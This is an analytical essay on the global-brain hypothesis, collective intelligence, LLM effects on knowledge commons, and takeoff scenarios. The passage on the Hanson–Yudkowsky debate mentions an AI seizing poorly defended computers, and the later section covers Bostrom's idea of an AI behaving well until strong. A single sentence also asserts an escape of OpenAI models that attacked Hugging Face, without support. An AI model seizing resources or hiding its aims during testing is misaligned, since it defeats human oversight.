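Jason Burton and colleagues (2024), in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, describe how models trained on people's writing could help or harm collective intelligence. Models can translate, help hesitant people express themselves, and summarise discussions too long for anyone to read. But they might also make people's ideas more alike, give a false impression of consensus, and weaken the incentive to contribute to public sources such as Wikipedia.

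There is some evidence for the benefits. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a language model to draft statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

The evidence of a loss is clearest on Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) compared the site with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the others. Experienced users cut back about as much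 as beginners, so the site lost more than simple questions. But *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Gordon Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found no such fall in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people also go there for company.

A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster and better answer, but leaves no public trace for the next person with the same problem. Stigmergy stops working if people keep using the shared store without adding to it. This is worse than ordinary free riding because the models were trained on the old answers and will have fewer new ones to learn from.

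The effect on Wikipedia is smaller and less certain. Neal Reeves and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia engagement*, studied twelve language editions and found no fall in readers or editors, though readership grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. Liang Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, found that views and edits fell more for articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce well. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that page views by people were about 8% lower than a year earlier, which it blamed on AI summaries in search results and the popularity of video. Fewer readers probably means fewer future editors, but a lasting fall in editing would be much stronger evidence of harm than a fall in readership.

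Machine-written text is also entering the store. Creston Brooks and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained substantial AI-generated text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the output of the previous one and found that rare cases disappeared first and the text eventually became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that this did not happen if each model was also trained on the original human data. Old human writing still exists, so sudden collapse is unlikely, and a slow shortage of new human knowledge is the more realistic risk.

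### Networks made of AI agents

Researchers can now test collective intelligence in networks without people. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded them if both chose the same name from a list. Each agent could see only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name. Some populations favoured particular names even though individual agents had no such preference, and a large enough minority committed to another name could switch everyone to it. Agents can therefore form conventions without a leader, but agreeing on a name is little evidence that a group can find the right answer to a problem.

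In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Chen Qian and colleagues tested problem-solving by networks of up to a thousand agents, where each agent improved a draft and passed it on, much as in the Global Brain Institute's model. As the number of agents grew, quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into parts, but 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last.

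Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is less controlled but much larger. It claimed 1.5 million registered agents, though the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Ming Li and colleagues found that agents there hardly changed in response to one another and that none gained lasting influence. They attributed this partly to the lack of a shared memory. Despite their large numbers and constant communication, the agents did not form a collective mind, and they lacked the shared memory that is essential in Heylighen's theory of stigmergy.

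### Which expectations came true

Heylighen's 2002 essay is useful for judging the hypothesis because it described everyday uses of a global brain. Many of his examples concerned transport.

| Expectation in 2002 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Live directions that follow a traveller's position | Routine on phones |
| Automatic payment at the end of each leg of a journey | Common in many cities |
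| Drivers who share their cars for a fee that software negotiates | Common as ride-hailing, with prices that companies set |
| Charges that rise as sensors measure more pollution | Very rare |
| Software that picks out relevant items from billions | Common, but often tuned to hold attention |
| Faster economic growth and less instability | No lasting rise in world growth, and a financial crisis in 2008 |

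The expectations that came true mostly help individuals or earn money for companies. The Web also became the kind of world memory that Otlet and Wells had imagined, and machines can now combine its contents to answer new questions. The expectations that failed mostly involve harm that people do to others, such as pollution, or the stability of the whole system. Software can calculate a pollution charge in seconds, but someone needs the authority to impose it, and drivers have to accept it.

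## Whether a planetary network could have a mind

Heylighen's models concern how networks solve problems, and a network could answer every question it received without feeling anything. Some writers have made the stronger claim that humanity is acquiring a mind, with thoughts or feelings that belong to no single person. Others suggest that humanity could learn to regulate the planet, roughly as a body regulates its temperature.

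The abilities to solve problems, to control one's surroundings and to feel can occur separately. A chess computer solves problems but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. A thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling the heat. A newborn baby feels pain long before it can solve a problem or control its surroundings.

| Ability | What it would mean for a world network | Evidence that would support it |
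|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | It finds answers that its members could not find separately | It beats its best members on many kinds of task chosen in advance |
| Regulating the planet | It notices harmful changes in the air, the seas or living things and corrects them | Several corrections that come before serious damage |
| Having experience | There is something it feels like to be the network | A theory of consciousness that has passed tests on people and animals and also applies to networks |

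### Teilhard's argument

Church authorities kept Teilhard from publishing his main philosophical works, so *The Phenomenon of Man*, written by 1940, came out only after his death in 1955. He began with the idea that evolution is the basic process of the universe and never produces anything wholly new. Since people are conscious, he reasoned, consciousness must have existed in some faint form from the start, even in molecules. He concluded that all matter has an inner side, the "within", as well as the outer side that scientists study.

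From this idea he derived his law that complexity and consciousness rise together, as EBSCO's *The Phenomenon of Man by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* explains. On this view, evolution had a direction, towards animals with better brains. In the ancestors of humans, consciousness crossed a threshold, as water does when it boils, and became aware of itself.

Reflective beings then formed the noosphere, which Teilhard's 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* describes as "an envelope of thinking substance". He expected the tightening economic and mental ties between people to produce a "super-consciousness". He called the end of this process the Omega Point and, according to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, identified it with Christ. Individual minds would survive within it because love would join them without dissolving them.

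The first step is the weakest, because organisation often produces properties that the parts lack. A glass of water is liquid, though no single molecule in it is. Consciousness could likewise arise in brains without any trace of it in molecules. Even if every molecule did have a trace, it wouldn't follow that connected people form one larger consciousness, since a heap of slightly conscious sand grains need not itself be conscious.

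### Medawar's review and Teilhard's defenders

In 1961 the Nobel-winning biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the English translation in a review titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, calling the greater part of the book "nonsense". Teilhard had offered it as a scientific treatise, but he used words such as "energy" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on the authority of their scientific meanings. He described consciousness sometimes as a form of energy, sometimes as a dimension and sometimes as a kind of particle. He also wrote that complexity increases in geometrical progression from simple animals to higher ones, though nobody had a scale on which to measure this. Yet he called the first cells "infinitely complex", which left little room for complexity to increase.

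Medawar allowed that Teilhard may have been trying to say something reasonable. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, so evolution has sometimes increased the amount of information in living things. But information is not the same thing as consciousness. An onion's genome is about five times as long as a person's, though length is a crude measure of information.

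The most damaging objection to the global brain is that evolution has no main direction. Plants have thrived without nerves, and Teilhard had to set them aside as a special case. If evolution as a whole isn't heading towards consciousness, there is no trend to extend from individual brains to humanity.

Teilhard's admirers mostly defended the vision, and some of them gave up its claim to be science. Julian Huxley, the biologist who introduced the English edition, praised the discipline of Teilhard's thinking but could not fully accept his views on Christianity. *Teilhard de Chardin, Scientist and Seer*, a review of the theologian Charles Raven's book of that name, reports that Medawar had deeply offended Raven, probably by refusing to take Teilhard seriously as a thinker. *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin* accepts a suggestion that the vision came to Teilhard by intuition in boyhood,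 not from his scientific work. That may well be true, but accepting it means conceding Medawar's main point.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who welcomed attempts to resist a purely mechanical picture of life, was less hostile but reached a similar verdict. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reprints part of his review, in which he complained that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm, and that it left its problems as unsolved as before.

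### Vernadsky's noosphere

The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used the word "noosphere" to describe human thought and work changing the planet, which does not require a shared mind. In *Biosphere and Noosphere*, he wrote that people had mapped and settled the whole planet and that man was becoming "a mighty and ever-growing geological force". EBSCO's *Vernadsky Publishes The Biosphere* explains that his noosphere has physical effects but is not a physical layer like the atmosphere.

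*Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) reports that people have altered more than half of the Earth's land surface. Human activity also moves about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million.

The ability to change a planet is not evidence of a collective mind. About 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere, which changed the planet at least as much as industry has. Vernadsky was also unclear about when the noosphere begins, sometimes writing as if it already existed and sometimes as if it lay in the future.

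### Intelligence as a planetary process

Frank and colleagues, who study planets and life in the universe, ask whether a planet could use its power deliberately. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that living things acquire and apply on a planetary scale, and that is part of how the planet's air, water, rock and life work together. They describe their paper as a thought experiment, according to the University of Rochester, where Adam Frank works.

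They list five properties that such a planet should have:

- Emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways its parts do not.
- Networks that carry information across the planet.
- Information that means something to the system using it, as a rise in sugar does to a bacterium looking for food.
- Many semi-independent parts that adapt to one another and to the patterns they jointly produce.
- Self-maintenance, in which the system keeps producing the conditions it needs to continue.

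Modern Earth does badly on the last of these. Frank and colleagues call it an "immature technosphere", a planet where technology changes the climate without anyone steering the result. They rank it below pre-industrial Earth, when microbes and plants helped to keep conditions stable. Their view builds on the Gaia theory of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, who argued that life keeps the planet habitable through feedback. Critics object that natural selection cannot easily produce such regulation on a single planet, and a global society with no rivals faces much the same problem.

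Frank and colleagues measure the danger by dividing the time a population takes to grow by the time its emissions take to heat the planet to the limit the population can tolerate. If growth takes a hundred years and heating takes fifty, the ratio is 2, and the planet reaches that limit while the population is still growing. When the ratio is above 1, their simplified model can produce a rapid fall in population within a few generations.

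Their best example of planetary intelligence is the agreement that protected the ozone layer. They call it only "nascent", because separate governments made the decisions. A mature technosphere would routinely adjust its own activity to the planet's limits, without needing a world ruler. Because they define maturity partly by success at staying within those limits, the concept works better as a goal than as a prediction. The organisation Globaia has built on the paper to revive the idea under the name "Planetary Sapience". Globaia also treats it as something still to be achieved, saying it will emerge when people reach certain milestones of deliberate, coordinated change.

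Frank and colleagues define cognition broadly enough to include bacteria, which sense their surroundings, store information and act on it. A planet could be intelligent in that sense without having conscious experience.

### The argument from numbers

Peter Russell restated Teilhard's stronger claim in 1982, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress adapted it to the Internet in the 1990s. They argued that a complex system reaches a new level of organisation once it has enough parts communicating fast enough. They assumed that a brain had 10 billion nerve cells and that the world would soon have nearly 10 billion people.

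Heylighen pointed out that the brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, not 10 billion. More recent counts give about 86 billion, so a world population that peaks near 10 billion will fall far short of that number.

A believer could reply that the human brain sets too high a standard. A mouse has about 70 million nerve cells, and many people think that mice are conscious. But humanity passed 70 million more than two thousand years ago, so the number of people could not explain why a global mind should appear now. The explanation would have to be the speed and pattern of communication.

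Even in brains, the number of nerve cells is a poor guide to the mind. An African elephant has about three times as many nerve cells as a person. Roughly four-fifths of human nerve cells are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious.

### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, gives a much better argument for group minds. Materialism is the view that consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, with no immaterial soul. He argues as follows:

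1. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains are a lot like human ones.
2. Aliens that behaved like people would be conscious too, even if they had very different bodies.
3. It would not matter if the parts of such an alien were scattered, or were themselves animals.
4. Great intelligence isn't necessary, since rabbits manage without it. A fairly stupid group could therefore be conscious.
5. The United States has the features that materialists use to explain why brains are conscious.

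Two imaginary species support the third premise. One is a squid-like animal whose brain is spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals and keep thinking as one mind while they hunt far apart. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of nerve cells, and it can discuss Shakespeare even though none of the insects knows who he was.

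For the fifth premise, Schwitzgebel compares the flow of information in a country with that in a brain. A brain has about 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each, for a total of 100 trillion. An eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. There are about 300 million Americans, who spend most of their time looking at things people have made or arranged. If only one part in 300 of this visual input counts as communication between people, the total is again 100 trillion.

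This estimate is generous, because the eye compresses what it receives. Only about a million nerve fibres leave each eye, which cuts the total to 1 trillion. But a mouse's brain has at most about 100 billion connections on the same assumptions, so even the lower figure for the country is at least ten times the mouse's.

The country also uses information to pursue goals. It counts its people in a census, monitors its army, watches for asteroids and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

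### Replies to Schwitzgebel

One way to resist the conclusion is to deny that a conscious thing can have conscious parts. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi does so in integrated information theory, according to which consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information. If one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. A person's brain presumably integrates far more than the United States does, so by this rule the United States is not conscious.

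Schwitzgebel objects that the rule has a strange consequence. If each voter's brain scored 100 for integration, and one more ballot in a huge election raised the country's score from 99.9 to 100.1, every voter would lose consciousness, yet go on walking, talking and claiming to be awake. He also finds it odd that Tononi grants a trace of consciousness to a simple light sensor but rules it out for a nation.

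A defender of the theory could accept this result, since no real election comes close to that point. But the rule conflicts with Teilhard's idea of a planetary mind that unites individual minds. If the rule is correct, a planetary mind could not contain conscious people, so it would replace their minds.

Other philosophers put forward different conditions that a country might fail:

| Philosopher | Why a country might not be conscious | Schwitzgebel's reply |
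|---|---|---|
| Andy Clark | Consciousness needs large amounts of information exchanged in close synchrony | This would exclude intelligent aliens whose brains worked slowly |
| Fred Dretske | A country's statements get their meaning from other conscious beings | Those beings are parts of the country, not outsiders |
| Daniel Dennett | A country is so unlike a person that calling it conscious misleads | People can call it conscious without assuming that it feels as they do |
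| David Chalmers (who did not endorse the objection) | Its abilities come mostly from its people, not from the links between them | Much of a rabbit's ability to see a snake may also come from one part of its brain |

The objection Chalmers suggested seems the strongest, because it concerns something researchers can partly measure. A relevant dispute is whether small groups succeed because of their members' intelligence or because of how they work together. Studies of small groups don't show where a nation's abilities come from, but similar studies of large organisations could help.

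The philosopher François Kammerer proposed another principle for ruling out group consciousness in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel answered in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle might not rule out real groups, that it made a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it seemed designed just to avoid the conclusion that groups can be conscious.

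A materialist can also reject an earlier premise. Denying that anyone is conscious would be at least as strange as accepting a conscious country. Limiting consciousness to beings with language would exclude babies and rabbits, but perhaps not a country that issues statements. The remaining option is that consciousness requires nerve cells or something very like them. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be arbitrary to exclude every alien built differently. But his second premise rests on intuitions about creatures nobody has met, and a materialist can reasonably be less sure that they would be conscious than that rabbits are. He says that he may have shown only that materialists need better criteria, or that philosophers should distrust universal theories of mind.

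### From one country to the whole world

Even if the argument succeeds, it makes a stronger case for a conscious country than for a conscious planet. Schwitzgebel says that the United States does more than any individual person, but that this may not be true of humanity as a whole. Many of the features he cites, such as making threats, fighting wars and joining alliances, involve dealing with other countries. Humanity has nobody to negotiate with, and it seldom acts as a unit. By his criteria, many national minds would exist before a planetary one did.

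Schwitzgebel asks whether smaller systems, such as ExxonMobil or an aircraft carrier, would also be conscious, and whether they would have rights. He says he does not know.

### Evidence of experience

Scientists study human consciousness by comparing brain activity when people report seeing something with activity when they don't. This method doesn't work for a country. When a spokesperson announces that the nation is angry, her own consciousness is enough to explain her words, so they aren't evidence that the nation feels anything.

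Evidence that a planetary network had a mind would have to come indirectly, from a theory of consciousness that had succeeded with people and animals. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscience laboratories, published an experiment on 256 people that tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when one part of the brain broadcasts it to many others. The results matched some predictions of each theory and contradicted others.

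If consciousness turns out to depend on fast, synchronised activity in dense tissue, a world of people exchanging messages over minutes and days is almost certainly not conscious. Global workspace theory would be more favourable to a planetary mind because newspapers and television, like the workspace in a brain, broadcast selected information to many specialised parts. Its supporters would still have to show that broadcasting between people does the same job as broadcasting within a brain.

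## One self-improving machine or a whole network

A world network might solve problems better than any of its members, even if it had no feelings. The next burst of progress could then come from the network instead of one machine that redesigns itself, and no single project would control it.

### Vinge's case for the Internet

In the first version of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He thought it was improving faster than any other way of combining people with machines, and he took its growth without a central plan as evidence of its potential. He also thought it already had a "group mind" in Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups where system administrators got help from strangers. He believed that the computers of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without that help.

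Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification. He expected it to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human mind. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. But he didn't think the approach was safe. Amplified individuals could become a sinister elite, and an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare.

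When Vinge revised the essay for a magazine later that year, he kept the remark about the Internet's rapid progress but cut the prediction that it might come first. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he still listed an intelligent Internet as a possible path. He preferred a "soft takeoff", which would take years, to a "hard" one, which might take less than 100 hours. He hoped the Internet would let large numbers of people follow a soft takeoff and give advice.

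Usenet is evidence that a network can help its members solve problems, which is far short of the network itself "waking up" as an intelligent entity. The Internet's biggest contribution to machine intelligence has been the text that language models learned from. The network did come first, as Vinge thought it might, but separate companies own the language models that came out of it.

### Heylighen's brain in a vat

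In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen used the philosophers' image of a brain kept alive in a tank, cut off from the world, against Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. He held that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange between senses, muscles and surroundings, so a closed system could not become intelligent by working on itself. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a distributed form, as a global brain.

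In battery research, for example, a program could generate a million designs in an hour, but people would still have to build and test the promising ones. Those people, and the laboratories and suppliers they rely on, are part of the system that is improving.

Chalmers replied that engineers could supply whatever a closed system lacks. They could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen also suggested that an AI without values would improve more and more slowly and then level off. Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values need a rich environment, which an AI could have too.

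A machine with access to the Internet already has much of what Heylighen said intelligence needs. It can exchange messages with people, run experiments on other computers and operate laboratory equipment. Engineers also can't count on keeping a machine isolated, as the escape of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face showed. Language models are evidence against a strict version of his view, because they learned to write and program without bodies. But they learned from the writing of people who had bodies and lived in societies, so their success doesn't show that an isolated mind could have done the same.

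Chalmers's reply therefore counts against the claim that a machine cannot become superhuman, but it does not show that the machine would leave everyone else behind. A machine that relied on a network could still pull ahead of it, just as a factory's owners can grow much richer than the hundreds of suppliers it relies on. Whether that happened would depend on how quickly the machine's improvements spread to others.

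### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a local runaway

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but they disagreed about whether a single hand-written program might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

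Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve those same tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that the project would have survived even if Engelbart had been able to look at modern software, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

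Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap is small when information leaks, because rivals copy the leader, and when firms buy from one another, because suppliers share the winner's gains. It is large when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread to many peoples. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

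Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought the most important factor was how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet humans took over the planet, so a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He expected AI projects with different values to share less than scientists such as Engelbart did. He suggested that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs.

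Hanson replied that economies are full of loops in which growth helps growth. For example, cheaper transport allows more specialisation, including in making transport cheaper. Few of these loops lead to an explosion, partly because people pick the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky answered that all these loops had run at the speed of human thought, and that engineers who thought a million times faster should make faster progress, though he declined to say how much faster.

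Hanson expected brain emulations and Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs, but neither foresaw that capable AI would come from large neural networks. The record since then supports Hanson's view that insights leak between competing projects. Google researchers published the transformer, one of the field's largest single insights, in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the following year.

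### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies improve their software along the same curve, with one three months behind, and neither benefits from the other's advances. As before, machine-run research accelerates if a + b from the research equation is above 1, and the leader's first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's at the same moment.

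| Leader's improvement so far | a + b = 2 | a + b = 1.2 | a + b = 1 | a + b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13× | 1.17× | 1.19× | 1.21× |
| about 1,000× | 129× | 1.8× | 1.19× | 1.05× |
| about 1 million× | 131,000× | 8× | 1.19× | 1.01× |

In every column, the follower reaches each level three months after the leader. The lead becomes overwhelming only if growth accelerates strongly. In the first column, which uses the exponent from Bostrom's model, the leader's software doubles in less than nine hours once it has improved a thousandfold. Companies have needed far longer than that to train a leading model. With an exponent of 1.2, the leader would get a thousandfold ahead only about a month before the formula becomes infinite. By the time it had that lead, its software would double in about four days.

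A decisive lead of this kind therefore requires strong acceleration and improvements that don't have to wait for long training runs. Recent estimates put the sum closer to 1 than to 2. Leaks would shrink the lead further, though a leader that used its profits to buy more chips could widen it.

### How concentrated AI progress has been

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models using a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. In early 2025 the best model's rating was 5.4% above the tenth best, down from 11.9% a year earlier, and the best two were 0.7% apart. Ratings were close to 1,400, so a 5.4% gap means users preferred the first model to the tenth about 61% of the time. Over roughly the same year, the lead of closed models over open ones, whose weights anyone can download, fell from about 8% to 1.7%. Users' votes are a limited measure, since two models can answer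 everyday questions equally well even if only one of them can do research.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its Capabilities Index, it put the average lag at about three months. One important advance had spread faster than the 2024 estimate would suggest. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

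These figures favour a spread-out process over a runaway in one project, but they cover only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During such a delay, a company can use the new model in its own research while competitors cannot yet copy it. If AI systems begin to do most of the research, companies will have more reason to keep the best ones to themselves, as UberTool did. Progress is also concentrated by country. The same Stanford report counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe.

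### An explosion among many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the sociologist James Evans and two colleagues at Google, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, reject the idea of a single self-improving mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing allowed institutions to do what no member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that his accounts helped to run.

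Their newest evidence comes from inside AI models. Evans and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve hard problems partly by simulating a debate in which different viewpoints question and correct one another. Strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy, and training that rewarded only correct answers also produced more of it. The researchers expect AI agents to create copies of themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, within a society of eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents.

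The experiments are good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but they do not show that power will be spread among many parties. The debate takes place inside one model, which one company trained and can copy as often as it likes. A million cooperating copies could be as social as Evans and colleagues describe and still belong to a single project, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. The historical evidence has a similar gap, since early humans were many minds in many groups and chimpanzees still lost out to them.

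Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single supreme mind will lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. They would put more effort into institutions for AI agents, such as roles with fixed duties, like those of judge and jury, and government AI systems that audit companies' systems. These checks would be useful even if Evans and colleagues are wrong about the form an intelligence explosion would take, but they depend on no single system being strong enough to ignore them.

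### A singleton, a global brain or many powers

Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if it has a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own position. That agency could be a dominant AI, a world government or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. A global brain is different in principle, because nobody is in charge of it. But a global brain that could reliably restrain free riders would need enforceable rules, which could make it a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The present Internet is neither a singleton nor a global brain of this kind, because it spreads knowledge well but cannot enforce rules.

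In a world of many competing powers, nobody controls the outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would lead to this kind of world. There would be time to test weaker systems first and many chances to influence events, but ordinary political and economic competition would decide most of what happened. The competing powers would still face the free-rider problem. A singleton could solve it, but like Stewart's world ruler, it would have no rival to correct its mistakes.

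The danger of this competition would depend partly on how much risk the competitors accept. Hanson argued that evolution favours caution about risks that threaten a whole lineage. Suppose a gamble triples a lineage's resources half the time and destroys the lineage the other half. The average result is a gain of 50%, but a lineage that takes the gamble ten times has only 1 chance in 1,024 of surviving. He concluded that the lineages that survive over the long run will be those that avoid such bets.

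Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, disagreed about contests for everything within reach, such as a war for the solar system. He thought a lineage would value a 1% chance of winning it all as much as a guaranteed 1% share, so it would have little reason to prefer peace. Hanson replied that evolution could not have produced a special attitude to final contests, because there had been no earlier ones to select for it. Both were reasoning about creatures shaped by many generations of competition. The first powerful AI systems will get their aims mostly from training, so their caution will depend more on their developers than on that kind of competition.

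## Religious patterns, inevitability and politics

AI developers' caution depends partly on what they believe about the future. Some critics trace those beliefs to religion or to old political ideas, and others reject the assumption that nobody can stop the technology. Such criticisms can explain why people hold a belief without showing that it is false.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the forecasts in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI". His *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares these forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation.

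| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies limit learning, and then they die |
| What will end it, and soon | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of superhuman minds |
| The new body | A glorified, angelic one | A machine that holds a copied mind |
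| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

Geraci argues that the writers he discusses draw cultural authority from the Bible's themes of salvation, though nearly all of them reject its God. He shows that their books had some influence. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology law that passed in 2003, and Singularity University, which he helped to found, had more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places. But at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such claims.

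It is harder to show that religion caused the forecasts. Geraci compares the West with Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in objects as well as people, and priests performed rituals when factories first installed robots. The comparison suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, though Japan and the West differ in many other ways. The likeness to Christianity is also incomplete. Geraci and Robinson report the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's observation that advocates of a posthuman future are at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence. Lincoln Cannon, in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), holds that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

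None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong, and Geraci does not say it does. People told myths about human flight for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Similarly, whether a machine can outthink people does not depend on why anyone first hoped for it.

The likeness is still a reason to check how believers choose their evidence. Someone who badly wants an event to happen may notice the facts that point to it and overlook the rest, as Teilhard did when he set plants aside. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, tested the common suspicion that forecasters predict human-level AI just in time to save their own lives, and found no such link with age. But more than a third of the 95 predictions it studied put the event 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, which is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away to be hard to check. Sceptics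 can choose evidence badly too, and the conviction that no machine could ever match a person may come partly from belief in the soul.

### Arguments that share a form

Comparing an argument to a religious one proves more when the two have the same structure, because an objection to one may then apply to the other. In 2010 a member of the online forum LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. This idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk, resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* uses it to show how communities that openly reject religion return to religious stories. The usual objection to Pascal is that a different god might punish believers. Likewise, a different machine might punish those who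 helped to build its rival, so the basilisk gives nobody a reason to act.

Bostrom has argued that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good aims. *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* compares this argument with sceptical theism, which holds that suffering is poor evidence against a good God because God may have reasons that people can't grasp. Critics reply that people could then learn almost nothing about God from the world. If Bostrom's argument similarly implies that people can learn almost nothing about an AI's aims from its behaviour, that is either a reason to reject the argument or an extra reason to worry. The parallel is imperfect, because engineers can examine an AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

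Another charge is that belief in the singularity is fideism, or belief based on faith instead of argument. Like a miracle, the singularity would be hugely important, and nobody has seen it. On this view, a careful person should therefore accept it only on an argument with no weak step, and Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain. Vinge replied that such standards are useless outside mathematics. He preferred to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

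The charge is fair against people who were sure, but not against people who give odds. If each of Chalmers's three premises had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, his conclusion would have a chance of about 34%. Accepting those odds doesn't require faith, and they would be enough to justify preparing. The evidence has also changed since 2012, when critics who made the charge suggested testing whether a machine could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Language models now do this routinely.

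### Vinge's argument that nobody can stop it

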